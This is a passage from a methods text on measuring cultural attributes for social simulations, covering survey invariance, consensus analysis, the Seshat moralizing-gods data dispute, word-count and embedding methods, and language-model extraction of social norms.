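The axes have been found in more than one sample. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) recounts that Inglehart first found them in surveys from 1990 and 1991, where they explained over half of the variance between countries in more than 20 variables. They emerged again from the next surveys, which added 23 countries. The 2023 version covers 111 countries and societies, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023). Many countries have moved towards secular and self-expression values as their people became richer and better educated, but countries have largely kept their relative positions. Inglehart and Baker had already reported both patterns for 65 societies in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*. A modeller who uses old scores may therefore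 rank countries about right but get their current levels wrong.

The names of the axes are less reliable than the countries' positions on them. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the second axis as showing how free people are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives. The village modeller needs that information, but none of the five questions behind the axis mentions relatives. They concern security, happiness, homosexuality, petitions and trust, and the link to kinship is the researchers' interpretation of why those answers go together. That interpretation may be sound, but it can't replace asking people what they owe their relatives. The axis names call for the same caution when researchers put the ten questions to a language model and plot it among the countries.

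### Why the same answer can mean different things

Both sets of scores depend on people in different countries using the questionnaire in the same way. Translation is the most obvious threat to this, because IBM's employees answered in their own languages and some of the differences between countries could have come from the wording. Hofstede's managers in Lausanne all answered in English and showed similar differences, so he concluded that translation was not the cause. This is decent evidence for those questions, though managers who study in English in Switzerland are not very typical of their countries.

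Survey teams usually check a translation by having a second translator turn it back into English. This catches mistranslations, but it can miss a correctly translated phrase that refers to different people in different countries. Delhey, Newton and Welzel showed in 2011 that the standard question on whether "most people" can be trusted has this problem. Respondents in China and other countries with a Confucian tradition tended to think of a narrower circle, closer to the people they knew. A modeller who treats China's high score as a measure of trust in strangers will make simulated people too trusting of strangers.

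People also differ in how they use a scale, and some tend to agree with any statement. Suppose two villages have the same opinion of obedience, 3 out of 5, but people in the second add half a point to every answer out of politeness to the interviewer. The second village will average 3.5. Researchers can correct for this by adding a statement that expresses the opposite view, such as "young people should make up their own minds". The second village also averages 3.5 on that statement, which becomes 2.5 when the researcher reverses the scale, so the two statements together average 3, the villagers' actual opinion.

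Reversed statements don't help with people who favour the ends of the scale, because someone who turns a mild 4 into a 5 will also turn a mild 2 into a 1. Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson looked for this habit in 1995 among high-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Asian students chose the midpoint more often, and the Americans chose the extremes more often than any other group. The differences were small and did not alter the comparisons between the countries' averages, so the habit is worth checking for but doesn't rule out using surveys.

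A third problem, which is harder to see in the data, is that people usually rate themselves against those around them. For example, a young man who obeys his elders seven times in ten, in a village where everyone else obeys nine times in ten, may consider himself rather disobedient and rate his obedience as 2. His cousin in town obeys four times in ten, but rates himself 4 because his neighbours obey only two times in ten. The cousin then scores as more obedient, although he obeys less often.

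The psychologist Steven Heine and his colleagues called this the reference-group effect in 2002 and tested it. Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but standard questionnaires did not show this difference. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed the group people were asked to compare themselves with. Differences were also larger between people from different cultural backgrounds who lived in the same country, and so shared more of a common standard, than between people in different countries. The evidence for the effect is strong, although the argument assumes that the experts were right about collectivism.

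One solution is to ask for facts, such as "Did you attend the last council?", which people can answer without comparing themselves with their neighbours. Another is to have everybody rate the same short story about an invented person, which shows what standard each respondent applies. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues used such stories in 2004 to compare how much say people felt they had in government. Before any adjustment, Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans, who had recently voted out a party that had ruled for seven decades. After the researchers adjusted for how each person had rated the stories, the order reversed. The adjustment works only if people apply the same standard to the invented person as to themselves.

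These problems matter less to a modeller who studies one village. Its young men share a language and neighbours, so their answers may still rank them correctly against each other even if the village average cannot be usefully compared with a town's.

### Measurement invariance

Statisticians have a general way to check whether a set of questions works alike in two groups. They assume that each answer depends on the construct in a simple way:

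answer = intercept + loading × deference + error

Deference here runs from 0 to 1. The intercept is the answer to expect from somebody with no deference at all, and the loading is how much the answer rises as deference goes from 0 to 1. The error covers everything else that affects one person's reply. A questionnaire has measurement invariance when this equation is the same in each group, and there are three levels of it:

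| Level | What must be the same in each group | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which construct | Whether the construct has the same general make-up |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the construct is related to other things, such as income or age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' averages |

Suppose that on a ten-point question the answer is 2 + 5 × deference in one village and 3 + 5 × deference in another, perhaps because people in the second village think it rude to give a low number. Average deference is 0.4 in both, so the average answer is 4 in the first village and 5 in the second. A modeller who applies the first village's equation to the second will calculate an average deference of (5 − 2) / 5, or 0.6. In the council model, the young men's choice switches when the weight on deference reaches 0.5,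 so her simulated young men will attend when the real ones would have gone to town.

Equal loadings are useful even without equal intercepts. In both villages an extra 0.1 of deference adds half a point to the answer, so she can ask whether landless men defer less than landowners within each village and compare the size of that gap across the two. If the loading were 5 in one village and 2.5 in the other, the same real gap would look half as large in the second. If the questions do not all measure deference in both villages, because standing up for an elder expresses deference in one and ordinary politeness to everybody in the other, she cannot use them to compare deference between the villages.

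Researchers usually test the levels in order. They fit the equations to each group separately, then force the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts as well, checking at each step how much worse the fit becomes. A common rule of thumb allows the comparative fit index, a measure of fit from 0 to 1, to fall by no more than 0.01 per step.

Large surveys often pass the test for loadings but usually fail the one for intercepts. In 2008, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Shalom Schwartz tested the values questions of the European Social Survey across 20 countries. The loadings were equal enough, although the researchers had to merge some of the ten intended values, leaving seven. The intercepts differed too much for anyone to safely rank all 20 countries by their averages, even though most of them are neighbours and the survey is one of the most careful in the world. José Alemán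 and Dwayne Woods judged the value scales from the World Values Survey more harshly in 2016, concluding that researchers could at best compare them among a small number of rich democracies.

Some researchers reply that the test is too strict. Five questions in 50 countries give 250 intercepts, and it would be surprising if every question had the same intercept in every country. One relaxed version requires only two questions to work the same way everywhere, which is enough to put the groups on a common scale. Another lets every intercept vary a little, provided that the variations roughly cancel out. This works better when a scale has many questions. If each of ten questions has a random error of about half a point in a given country, their average will be off by only about 0.16. But a habit such as agreeing with everything shifts all ten answers in the same direction, so averaging them does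 not reduce the error.

In a more radical defence, Welzel and Inglehart argued in 2016 that a country's score can be meaningful even if individuals' answers are uncorrelated across the questions behind it, as long as country scores are related to the outcomes that theory predicts, such as democracy. This is much the same as Hofstede's reason for working with averages. It has some force for questions about countries, because a score that keeps predicting outcomes must contain some information, but wealth or shared history could produce the same relationships. The defence also does not help a modeller set the deference of one simulated villager, because Welzel and Inglehart give up the claim that the score measures anything in an individual.

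### Finding a group's shared answers without an answer key

A modeller often needs to know a community's rules more than its members' opinions of themselves. For example, she may need to know whether a young man must ask an elder's permission before he takes a job in town, or whether a younger brother may speak first at the council. Villagers can answer yes or no, but an outsider doesn't know which villagers know the customs well and has no list of correct answers to check them against.

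Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to use the pattern of agreement among informants to estimate both the correct answers and how much each informant knows. "Correct" here means what the group holds to be true. Their method, cultural consensus analysis, assumes that one set of correct answers applies to everyone in the sample and that informants answer without conferring. It also assumes that a given informant is equally likely to know the answer to any of the questions, so the questions should cover a single subject and be about equally difficult.

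Call an informant's knowledge *d*, the share of questions to which he knows the answer. On the rest he guesses, with an even chance of saying yes or no. Two informants both know the answer to a question with probability *d*₁ × *d*₂, and then they agree. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, so they agree half the time. The probability of agreement is therefore:

*p* = *d*₁*d*₂ + (1 − *d*₁*d*₂) / 2

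Rearranged, this gives *d*₁*d*₂ = 2*p* − 1. Suppose the modeller questions three villagers, Amin, Bashir and Karim. Amin and Bashir agree on 86 per cent of the questions, Amin and Karim on 77 per cent, and Bashir and Karim on 74 per cent. The three products are:

- Amin × Bashir = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72
- Amin × Karim = 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54
- Bashir × Karim = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48

The modeller can now calculate how much each person knows without knowing any of the correct answers. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Amin's knowledge: 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. So Amin's knowledge is 0.9, Bashir's is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and Karim's is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6.

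With more informants, there are more pairs than people (ten informants make 45 pairs), and real data never fit exactly, so a computer finds the values of *d* that come closest to reproducing all the agreements at once.

The next step is to work out the answers by weighting each informant's vote by ln[(1 + *d*) / (1 − *d*)], the logarithm of his odds of being right. Amin knows 90 per cent of the answers (*d* = 0.9) and guesses half of the rest correctly, so he is right 95 per cent of the time. His odds are therefore 19 to 1, and his weight is 2.94. Bashir's odds are 9 to 1, for a weight of 2.20, and Karim's are 4 to 1, for a weight of 1.39.

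Suppose Amin says that a young man must ask permission, and Karim and Bashir say he need not. The weighted votes are 2.94 to 3.59, so the best estimate is that he need not ask, but the probability is only about 65 per cent (odds of 36 to 19). If Amin and Karim say yes and Bashir says no, the probability of yes is 89 per cent. If all three say yes, it is 99.9 per cent. If Amin's knowledge were 0.95 instead of 0.9, his odds of 39 to 1 would outweigh the other two combined.

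Romney and colleagues tested the method on 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions for which they did have the answers, using responses from 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. Their estimates of how much each student knew, calculated only from agreement among the students, correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The method also recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. The exception was a question about the star of the film *Spartacus* that most of the students got wrong. With responses from only four of the students, two of whom knew rather little, the method still recovered 37.

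Agreement shows what a group believes, but the belief can be false, as in the *Spartacus* mistake. This does not matter for norms, because a rule that everybody recognises is the group's rule. However, villagers asked how many families have left for the city could confidently agree on a wrong figure, which the modeller would then use.

Romney and colleagues also calculated how many informants a study needs. Settling 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions with 99 per cent confidence takes nine informants if their average knowledge is 0.7, and 23 if it is 0.5. Needing so few people is a major attraction of the method for work in a remote village. But these numbers depend on the method's assumptions, especially that there is only one set of answers.

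Researchers can check that last assumption with the same table of agreements. If everyone draws on one set of answers, differences in knowledge should explain nearly all of the pattern in the table. The first factor (the single pattern that accounts for most of the agreement) should therefore be several times as large as the second, and every informant should have a positive value on the first.

In a town in Guatemala, Weller had asked people to sort 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines. Many writers had taken the hot-cold distinction to be a basic belief in Latin America. The answers about contagion fitted the model very well: the first factor accounted for 69 per cent of the variance and the second for 8, and average knowledge was 0.82. For hot and cold medicines, the factors accounted for 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 of the 23 informants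 had negative knowledge scores. Romney and colleagues then analysed the other 12 separately, in case they formed a separate culture, but they didn't share one set of answers either. The informants evidently had no common view of which diseases needed which medicine, so a modeller who relied on the older literature would have encoded a belief they did not share.

Two real subcultures produce a different pattern. In a sample of three old and three young villagers, each might have a knowledge of 0.8 of their own generation's rules, and the two sets of rules might agree on only half of the questions, as they would by chance. Villagers of the same generation would then agree 82 per cent of the time, and villagers of different generations 50 per cent. This would produce two factors of exactly equal size, whereas one set of rules would produce only one factor. The modeller should then analyse each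 generation separately.

She can still miss a smaller division. If the generations agree on 90 per cent of the rules, the first factor is nine times as large as the second and every value on it is positive, so the sample passes as one culture. But the other 10 per cent might include the rule on whether young men must attend the council. She therefore has reason to compare old and young on the questions that matter most for the model, even when the sample passes.

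### Which method suits which attribute

William Dressler, an anthropologist at the University of Alabama, measures whether people know a cultural rule separately from whether they live by it, as the National Academies' *Linking Culture, Language, Behavior, and Data* (2018) reports. In the Brazilian city of Ribeirão Preto, he and his colleagues asked people to list the things they associated with a good family or a good life, and then to rate how important each was. They used consensus analysis to find which ratings people shared. They then turned the results into questionnaires about people's own lives to score how closely each person's life matched the local ideal. People whose social support fell furthest short of that ideal tended to have higher blood pressure, and the team found the same pattern ten years later.

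Some attributes don't fit a yes-or-no question or a scale. The anthropologist Naomi Quinn, whose work the National Research Council describes, analysed hundreds of hours of interviews with Americans about marriage. Her interviewees used hundreds of metaphors, such as calling a marriage well "put together" or comparing it to the Rock of Gibraltar. She sorted these into eight linked ideas, including that marriage should last and that it takes effort. This kind of study can reveal what an obligation means to people and which considerations a model has left out. But it is slow, the result depends a good deal on the analyst, and somebody still has to turn the findings into rules that a program can follow.

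| What the model needs | A suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that the group shares | Consensus analysis, with roughly 10 to 25 informants | One dominant factor, and no split on the crucial questions |
| How closely each person lives by the rule | Consensus analysis, then a checklist of each person's own conduct | That the items came from local people |
| Differences between people in one group | Several questions, half of them reversed | That the same person gives similar answers a month later |
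| Differences between the averages of groups | The same questions, plus questions of fact or short stories for everyone to rate | Equal intercepts, at least approximately |
| Broad contrasts between countries | Published country scores | The date, and the wording of the original questions |
| How people reason about an obligation | Long interviews | Whether a second analyst finds the same ideas |

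For the council, the modeller could use consensus analysis to establish whether attendance is a duty and then ask each young man which recent councils he attended. None of these methods gives her the weight of 0.6 directly, because a rating of 4 out of 5 for obedience contains no information about wages. To get the weight, she could also ask each man how much a day's work in town would have to pay for him to miss the council.

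## Deriving attributes from written text

Researchers can only give questionnaires to people they can reach. To model a valley that is closed to researchers, or village life in 1950, they have to rely on written texts such as ethnographies, court records, sermons, novels and online posts. They can have people read these texts and record what they find, count particular words, measure which words appear in similar contexts, or use a language model to identify the rules a passage implies. Leaving more of the interpretation to a program lets them cover more text, but makes it harder to trace a mistake to a particular sentence.

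### Coding texts by hand

An ethnography is an anthropologist's account of how a people live. Researchers code an ethnography by turning its prose into values for a fixed list of variables. In a model of a village, one variable could be whether a young man may contradict an elder in public, with three possible values: yes, no and not reported. A coder reads the text, chooses a value and notes the passage that supports it. A second coder does the same independently, and the two then discuss their disagreements.

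For *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) took 567 descriptions of rituals in 73 cultures from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. Pairs of experts recorded whether the participants sang, chanted, prayed, marched, danced or otherwise moved in unison, and agreed 89 per cent of the time on average.

Most rituals lack most of these features, however, so two coders will agree on many absences by chance. Suppose each coder finds dancing in 10 of 100 texts, but only six of those texts are the same. They agree on 92 texts, including 86 where neither found dancing. If each had picked 10 texts at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (92 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.56.

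The experts' average kappa was 0.57, with 0.92 for singing but only 0.25 for movement other than marching and dancing. Agreement on respect for elders is probably closer to the lower figure, because a sentence about a young man waiting by the door needs much more interpretation than one saying that people sang.

### How Seshat turned missing evidence into absence

Seshat: Global History Databank holds coded data on hundreds of past societies, century by century. Its best-known use concerned moralizing gods, which are gods or impersonal forces such as karma that punish people for wronging one another. According to one theory, belief in such gods helped strangers cooperate and so allowed societies to grow large. If so, the belief should appear before societies become large.

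Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, tested the theory that moralizing gods helped create complex societies, using data on 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years. They combined 51 measures into a score for social complexity from 0 to 1. In the 12 regions with data from both before and after moralizing gods appeared, complexity grew over five times as fast before as after. In ten of the 12, the gods appeared within a century of the region passing a score of 0.6, which corresponds to roughly a million people. They concluded that such gods may help hold large societies together but do not create them.

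Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) re-examined the data in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. Of the 801 observations on moralizing gods, 490 (61 per cent) were marked in Seshat as unknown or suspected unknown. The original analysis had converted all of them to "absent", and the original article did not mention this. Across the 12 regions, only one observation from before moralizing gods first appeared was a known absence, and it came from China's middle Yellow River valley.

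The gaps were also concentrated in one kind of society. The definition of a moralizing god required written evidence, and small, early societies mostly had no writing. In the invented figures below, 80 per cent of societies have such a god, whatever their size:

| | Large societies | Small societies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of societies | 50 | 50 |
| With evidence about their gods | 50 | 5 |
| With a moralizing god on record | 40 | 4 |
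| Share with such a god, leaving out unknowns | 80% | 80% |
| Share with such a god, counting unknowns as absent | 80% | 8% |

Belief does not depend on a society's size in this example, yet the recoded data make moralizing gods look ten times as common in large societies. Similarly, historical reconstructions suggest that Hawaiians believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing well before Europeans arrived, but in the dataset the belief begins only when Europeans arrived and recorded it.

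Whitehouse's team had considered this problem and pointed out that writing appeared before moralizing gods in nine of the 12 regions, by 400 years on average, so scribes had had time to mention such a god. That is a reasonable point about those centuries, although much early writing consists of accounts and lists, and it doesn't cover the time before writing.

Beheim and colleagues repeated the analysis without the unknowns, and again with two standard ways of filling them in. Each time, they found that moralizing gods were about as likely in very small societies as the original analysis had estimated for societies of a million people. They also dated the gods' first appearance in each region one century earlier, and found that complexity grew faster after that appearance than before it, the opposite of the published result.

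Conquest explains much of why a shift of one century could matter so much. In six of the 12 regions, the first recorded moralizing god arrived with conquerors or missionaries. For three of those regions, the dataset also switched to the conqueror's population, so a few thousand people became 18 to 22 million within a century. Because the data are recorded by century, this jump falls just before the god appears, and dating the god one century earlier puts the jump after it. A result that reverses so easily is weak support for either side. With the six regions removed, growth before and after the gods appeared did not differ reliably, and the critics had to date the gods 300 years earlier to place them before the growth. They consider 300 years cautious because their model puts the gods' real emergence about 960 years before the first record.

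In a reply, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, one of the original researchers argued that the reanalysis mishandles gods who spread from societies that were already complex, and that correcting this restores the original order, with complex societies first. The critics have a very strong case that the data did not support the published conclusion, but a much weaker one that the gods came first.

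Other critics questioned the codes themselves. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues used experts' data to recode the religion and ritual variables for 12 early Chinese states, and under a third of Seshat's codes agreed with theirs. For the same region, 110 coded values came from only 16 observations, because research assistants had copied values from one period into later ones. Seshat had coded the Late Shang dynasty as lacking a moralizing god based on one scholar's view, which two other specialists contradict. This is probably the one known absence mentioned above. For 63 per cent of the societies, the records listed no expert who had checked the coding, though the Seshat team replied that those records were out of date. Slingerland and colleagues work on a competing database and may have made errors of their own, but their count of copied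 values is easy to check.

Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the article in 2021. In 2022, Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues published a corrected and longer version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and reported that the main finding was unchanged.

The new coding was more careful. In *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) recorded ten features of each society's beliefs, such as whether punishment falls on the culprit or the whole group, and whether rulers can be punished too. They left unknown values out of the analysis. They used a separate code, "inferred absent", to extend a well-documented absence back in time as long as archaeologists saw no sign of conquest or migration, and they also ran the analysis without those inferences.

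They combined seven of the features into one score by starting at 1 and halving it for each absent feature. A religion with six of the seven scores 0.5, whereas simple averaging would give 0.86, so they also tried adding up the features. In the main analysis, the shift to strongly moralizing religion came on average about 300 years after a society became large. Warfare and farming appeared to drive both changes, and neither change appeared to drive the other.

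However, belief in moralizing punishment appeared, on average, about 1,000 years (median 450) before it became a religion's main concern. In many regions, a weak form of the belief may therefore have come before the growth in complexity. Turchin and colleagues also tested this weaker form and found no significant effect on complexity.

Lightner, Bendixen and Purzycki (2022), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, objected that every step of the new study, from coding to causal inference, made it impossible to test the hypothesis. Turchin answered in a blog post, *Big Gods and Big Societies*, that dated evidence can rule out a cause, because gods that appear after complexity rises can't have caused the rise. The logic is sound when the dates are right, but a belief is usually dated by its first surviving mention, so the order of events remains unsettled. Leaving out the unknowns doesn't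 solve this because, as Turchin's team acknowledges, societies with records differ from those without.

The village modeller has to decide when a text's failure to mention a rule is evidence that the rule did not exist. If a 300-page study of family life never mentions asking an elder's permission to take a job, a coder can reasonably infer that no such rule existed. If the source is a traveller's two-page note, the coder should leave the rule as "unknown". Earlier researchers on moralizing gods followed this principle, inferring that a society had no such gods only where a detailed account of its religion did not mention them.

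### Counting words

Counting words from a list is far cheaper than paying human coders. To measure respect, a program might count how often words such as *obey*, *honour*, *duty* and *elder* occur per 10,000 words of text. Anyone who uses the same list and texts will get the same count, whereas two human coders may code the same text differently.

Word counts don't show whether a writer uses a word to praise something or to attack it. In 2009, Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek built a well-known list of moral words, covering harm, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity, and applied it to sermons from liberal and conservative American churches. They expected conservative preachers to use more words about loyalty, but the raw counts misleadingly showed the opposite. Readers who checked the passages found that liberal preachers often used such words while urging people to think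 independently of the group.

Many words have several meanings. *Order* belongs on a list of words about authority, but it also occurs in "in order to" and in restaurant reviews.

Translating a word list into another language can also leave gaps. Chinese has a common word, *xiao*, for what children owe their parents, while English has only phrases such as "filial piety". A list that starts in English will probably omit it, and a Chinese text full of *xiao* will then score low on respect. Word forms are also harder to match in some languages. In English, a program can search for the stem *obey* and find *obeyed* and *obeying*, but a Turkish verb can take hundreds of endings. A list of nouns and verbs will also miss respect that speakers express through pronouns, as in Hindi.

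A modeller can estimate the damage by having native speakers mark every expression of respect in a sample of passages. Two figures come out of this. Precision is the share of the list's hits that really express respect, and recall is the share of all expressions of respect that the list catches. The corrected rate is the number of hits, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. With invented figures for English sermons and Pashto ones:

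| | English list | Translated Pashto list |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per 10,000 words | 60 | 30 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Corrected rate per 10,000 words | 50 | 50 |

The rates are equal, but the raw counts make it look as if the English preachers talk about respect twice as often. A survey question has the same fault when its intercept differs between countries.

Building part of the list locally is better still. When Akiko Matsuo and colleagues made a Japanese version of the moral word list in 2019, they asked Japanese people to describe situations where somebody had followed or broken each kind of moral rule. The list sorted the descriptions into the right categories. People's scores on a moral questionnaire also matched how often they used the listed words for harm and fairness, though the researchers found no such match for the other three categories.

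### Placing words on an axis

A word list contains only the words that somebody thought to include. Word embeddings avoid this by giving every word in a large body of text a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. A program adjusts the numbers until words that appear near similar words have similar vectors. *Lawyer* and *solicitor* end up with similar vectors, although the program is given no definitions.

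In 2019, Austin Kozlowski, Matt Taddy and James Evans used embeddings to study how twentieth-century books portrayed social class. They subtracted the vector for *poor* from the vector for *rich*, did the same for similar pairs of opposites, and averaged the differences. The average is a direction from poverty to wealth, and any other word has a position along it.

With only two numbers per word, a reader can do this by hand. Suppose the vectors are:

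- *rich* (0.8, 0.7) and *poor* (−0.1, 0.2), a difference of (0.9, 0.5)
- *affluent* (0.5, 0.9) and *needy* (−0.2, 0.2), a difference of (0.7, 0.7)

The average difference is (0.8, 0.6). A word's position on this axis is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The axis and the words below all have length 1, so this sum is the cosine of the angle between the word and the axis. It is 1 if the word points in the same direction as the axis, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if the word points in the opposite direction.

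| Word | Vector | Calculation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| opera | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 | 0.96 |
| bread | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.48 − 0.48 | 0 |
| shack | (−0.96, −0.28) | −0.77 − 0.17 | −0.94 |

Each word pair also has meanings of its own. *Poor* can describe bad weather, and *rich* can describe a sauce. Other pairs don't share those meanings, so averaging many pairs tends to cancel them out.

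Kozlowski and his co-authors compared words' positions on their axes with ratings Americans gave the same words in a survey, and the two broadly agreed. When they followed the axes through the century, they found that the general structure of class stayed stable while the economy changed, except that education became closely tied to wealth. This kind of evidence is hard to get any other way, because nobody can survey readers from 1910.

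The village modeller could build an axis of deference from pairs such as *respectful* and *insolent*, or *obedient* and *defiant*, and see where *son*, *soldier* and *elder* fall on it. But a high position for *elder* might mean either that elders respect others or that others respect them. "The son obeys the elder" and "the elder obeys the son" contain the same words, so the program learns much the same from either, which is a serious problem for a model in which one person defers to another.

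She also needs a lot of text, usually many millions of words, which few village languages have. She can check whether she has enough by training the program separately on two random halves of the collection. If *son* scores 0.4 in one half and −0.1 in the other, she can't rely on its position. Comparing languages is also difficult because each training run orients its vectors arbitrarily, so she can't compare the raw numbers for a Pashto word and an English one. She can compare their positions on an axis, but only if the pairs of opposites that define it mean the same thing in both languages, which is the translation problem again.

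### Extracting norms with a language model

A language model can state a whole rule, including who owes what to whom. Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022), in *NormSAGE*, built a system that does this with conversations. Their collection contains about 140,000 turns of dialogue. It includes American comedies such as *Friends*, series about families between two cultures, such as *Fresh Off the Boat* (Taiwanese Americans) and *Citizen Khan* (British Pakistanis), and a large set of Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos. The system works in five steps:

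1. A program cuts each transcript into passages of five lines.
2. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, reads a passage, with background such as a summary of the show where available, and proposes norms in English.
3. GPT-3 then answers whether each proposal is a correct or acceptable social norm. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.56 and "no" 0.14, the score is 0.56 / 0.70, or 0.8. The system discards proposals that score below 0.7.
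4. GPT-3 judges whether the passage supports the norm, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it. The first two both count as relevant, since people reveal a norm by breaking it as well as by following it. The system discards proposals with a relevance score below 0.6.
5. A program removes any norm whose vector is nearly identical to that of one already in the collection.

The resulting collection has more than 20,000 norms. To check quality, the researchers had ten paid online workers rate the output of several systems for each of 100 passages. The workers judged norms from GPT-3 alone to be among the best for 25.5 per cent of passages. The self-checks raised this to 51.3 per cent, and a more structured prompt raised it to 70.4 per cent. The full system's norms averaged 4.6 out of 5 for correctness, and norms from Chinese conversations did equally well.

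A rating of 4.6 doesn't show how many norms are wrong, and a worker may rate a familiar stereotype as correct. A harder test paired contradictory norms from two cultures and removed the cultures' names. People who knew both cultures matched each norm to the right one about 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so a score of 80 per cent is equivalent to recognising 60 per cent of the norms and guessing the rest. Accuracy was 74 per cent for American against Taiwanese norms and 82 per cent for American against Indian ones.

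The Indian comparison used only 123 turns of dialogue, or about 25 passages, from *Outsourced*, an American production about a salesman in India. One resulting norm is that it is polite in India to keep offering guests food even if they decline. This is plausible, but it may come from GPT-3's training data rather than the dialogue. The same model also generates and checks each norm, so an error it has learned about India can pass both steps.

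The wording of the check in step 3 creates another risk, because a model may confuse whether a norm is accurately described with whether it is acceptable. "Women do not speak at the council" may accurately describe a village's rule, but a model trained to be agreeable may still reject it. The filter would then remove the norms on which the village differs most from the model's own standards. In their 2025 survey, *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen note that researchers on language technology often overlook the difference between what a group believes is right and what is right. The modeller should ask separately whether the description is accurate and whether the norm is acceptable, and use only the first answer to filter.

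Other teams collect what people write about their own customs. In 2024, Weiyan Shi and colleagues built CultureBank, a collection of about 23,000 entries drawn from TikTok and Reddit comments. Their system groups similar comments and records how much people agree, to distinguish disputed customs from settled ones.

Models have improved greatly since GPT-3, and Goodall and colleagues tested how well seven newer ones could do the ethnographic coder's job. The models coded 115 features of the 567 ritual descriptions, and the best model's average F1 was 0.41. F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1. For example, if 20 texts mention dancing, and a model reports it in 30 texts and is right about ten of them, its F1 is 2 × 10 / (20 + 30), or 0.4.

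Results varied widely by type of feature. The best models scored above 0.6 on the purpose of a ritual and on whether people danced or sang, which ethnographers usually state outright, but below 0.3 on features such as psychological discomfort. One model matched the level of agreement between human experts on whether people danced in unison. Longer descriptions led the models to report more features that weren't there, whereas human coders were more likely to miss features that were. A single expert had coded nearly all of the 115 features, so some of the models' apparent false positives may be features that the expert missed.

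Running a model ten times and taking the most common answer improved F1 by only 0.01 or 0.02. Agreement between runs did help identify reliable answers. When nearly all the runs agreed, 81 per cent of answers were right, compared with 68 per cent when half or fewer did. But always answering "absent" would have been right about 84 per cent of the time, so even the consistent answers need checking.

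These scores probably understate what a modeller could achieve now. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, some were very small, and the researchers gave them no worked examples or extra training. Even with better models, experts will still disagree about some passages, and the tested models generally did worst on the features that the human coders disagreed about.

In a survey where over half the papers date from 2025, Chakraborty and colleagues describe two common ways of building cultural datasets. In one, people write questions and answers from local books, websites and images. In the other, a language model expands or structures material, and people often verify the result. Having local people check the output is an improvement on asking the model to check itself. The survey also found that researchers draw on social science theories and surveys less often than on other sources,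 so many datasets are larger but no clearer about which attribute they describe.

Extracted norms can also serve as training data for other models, which makes an uncorrected mistake harder to find later.

### What the texts leave out

All of these methods depend on who wrote and what they thought worth writing down. To check whether elders and others who write little are missing, a modeller can record each author's age, sex, education and home, where known, and compare the mix with a census. She can also compare the number of norms found for each group with the amount of text about it. If groups with ten times as much text appear to have ten times as many norms, the counts reflect how well documented the groups are.

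Outsiders wrote much of what survives about small societies. Turchin and colleagues complain that the standard ethnographic databases draw heavily on accounts from first contact or from fieldwork under colonial rule, and treat them as descriptions of societies that never change. Outsiders' accounts may also be biased. For example, an official who collected taxes through village elders had reasons to describe them as powerful. Coding insiders' and outsiders' texts separately will show whether they disagree. Where people from the community are available, the modeller can ask a dozen of them yes-or-no questions about the extracted norms and apply consensus analysis to the answers.

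Norms that everybody follows are the hardest to find in text, because people rarely mention them. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme showed in 2013 that frequency in text can be badly misleading, since a very large collection mentioned people being murdered more often than inhaling. Similarly, a village newspaper will report a son who struck his father but not the hundreds who stood up when their fathers came in. Complaints, apologies, court cases and advice to newcomers are useful because they state rules that people usually leave unsaid. The modeller can also ask residents what a stranger would get wrong in the first week, and count how many of their answers are already on the list of norms she derived from text.

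People also describe themselves as better than they are. Turchin and colleagues note that religious people often report more helpfulness than other people do, while studies that measure helping directly have had mixed results. A sermon on obedience may even be a sign that the young have stopped obeying. To measure the gap between what people write and what they do, researchers have to compare the texts with records of conduct, such as the council's attendance lists.

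AI-generated text is a newer problem. Chakraborty and colleagues report that researchers increasingly use language models to write the norms, stereotypes and moral scenarios in their datasets, and ordinary websites contain plenty of AI-generated text too. A modeller studying a Pashtun village may extract norms that a language model generated and mistake them for independent evidence of the village's customs. AI-writing detectors are unreliable on short posts, so it is safer to compare text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with later text. If the later posts are more alike in wording and show less disagreement about customs, the modeller should suspect that AI wrote some of them before concluding that the culture has changed.

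The extraction model can contaminate the results in a similar way, by reporting what it learned about a people in training instead of what the passage contains. To test for this, the modeller can replace "Pashtun" with an invented name and run the extraction again. If a norm disappears from the results, it probably came from the model and not from the text.

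## Deriving attributes from observed behaviour

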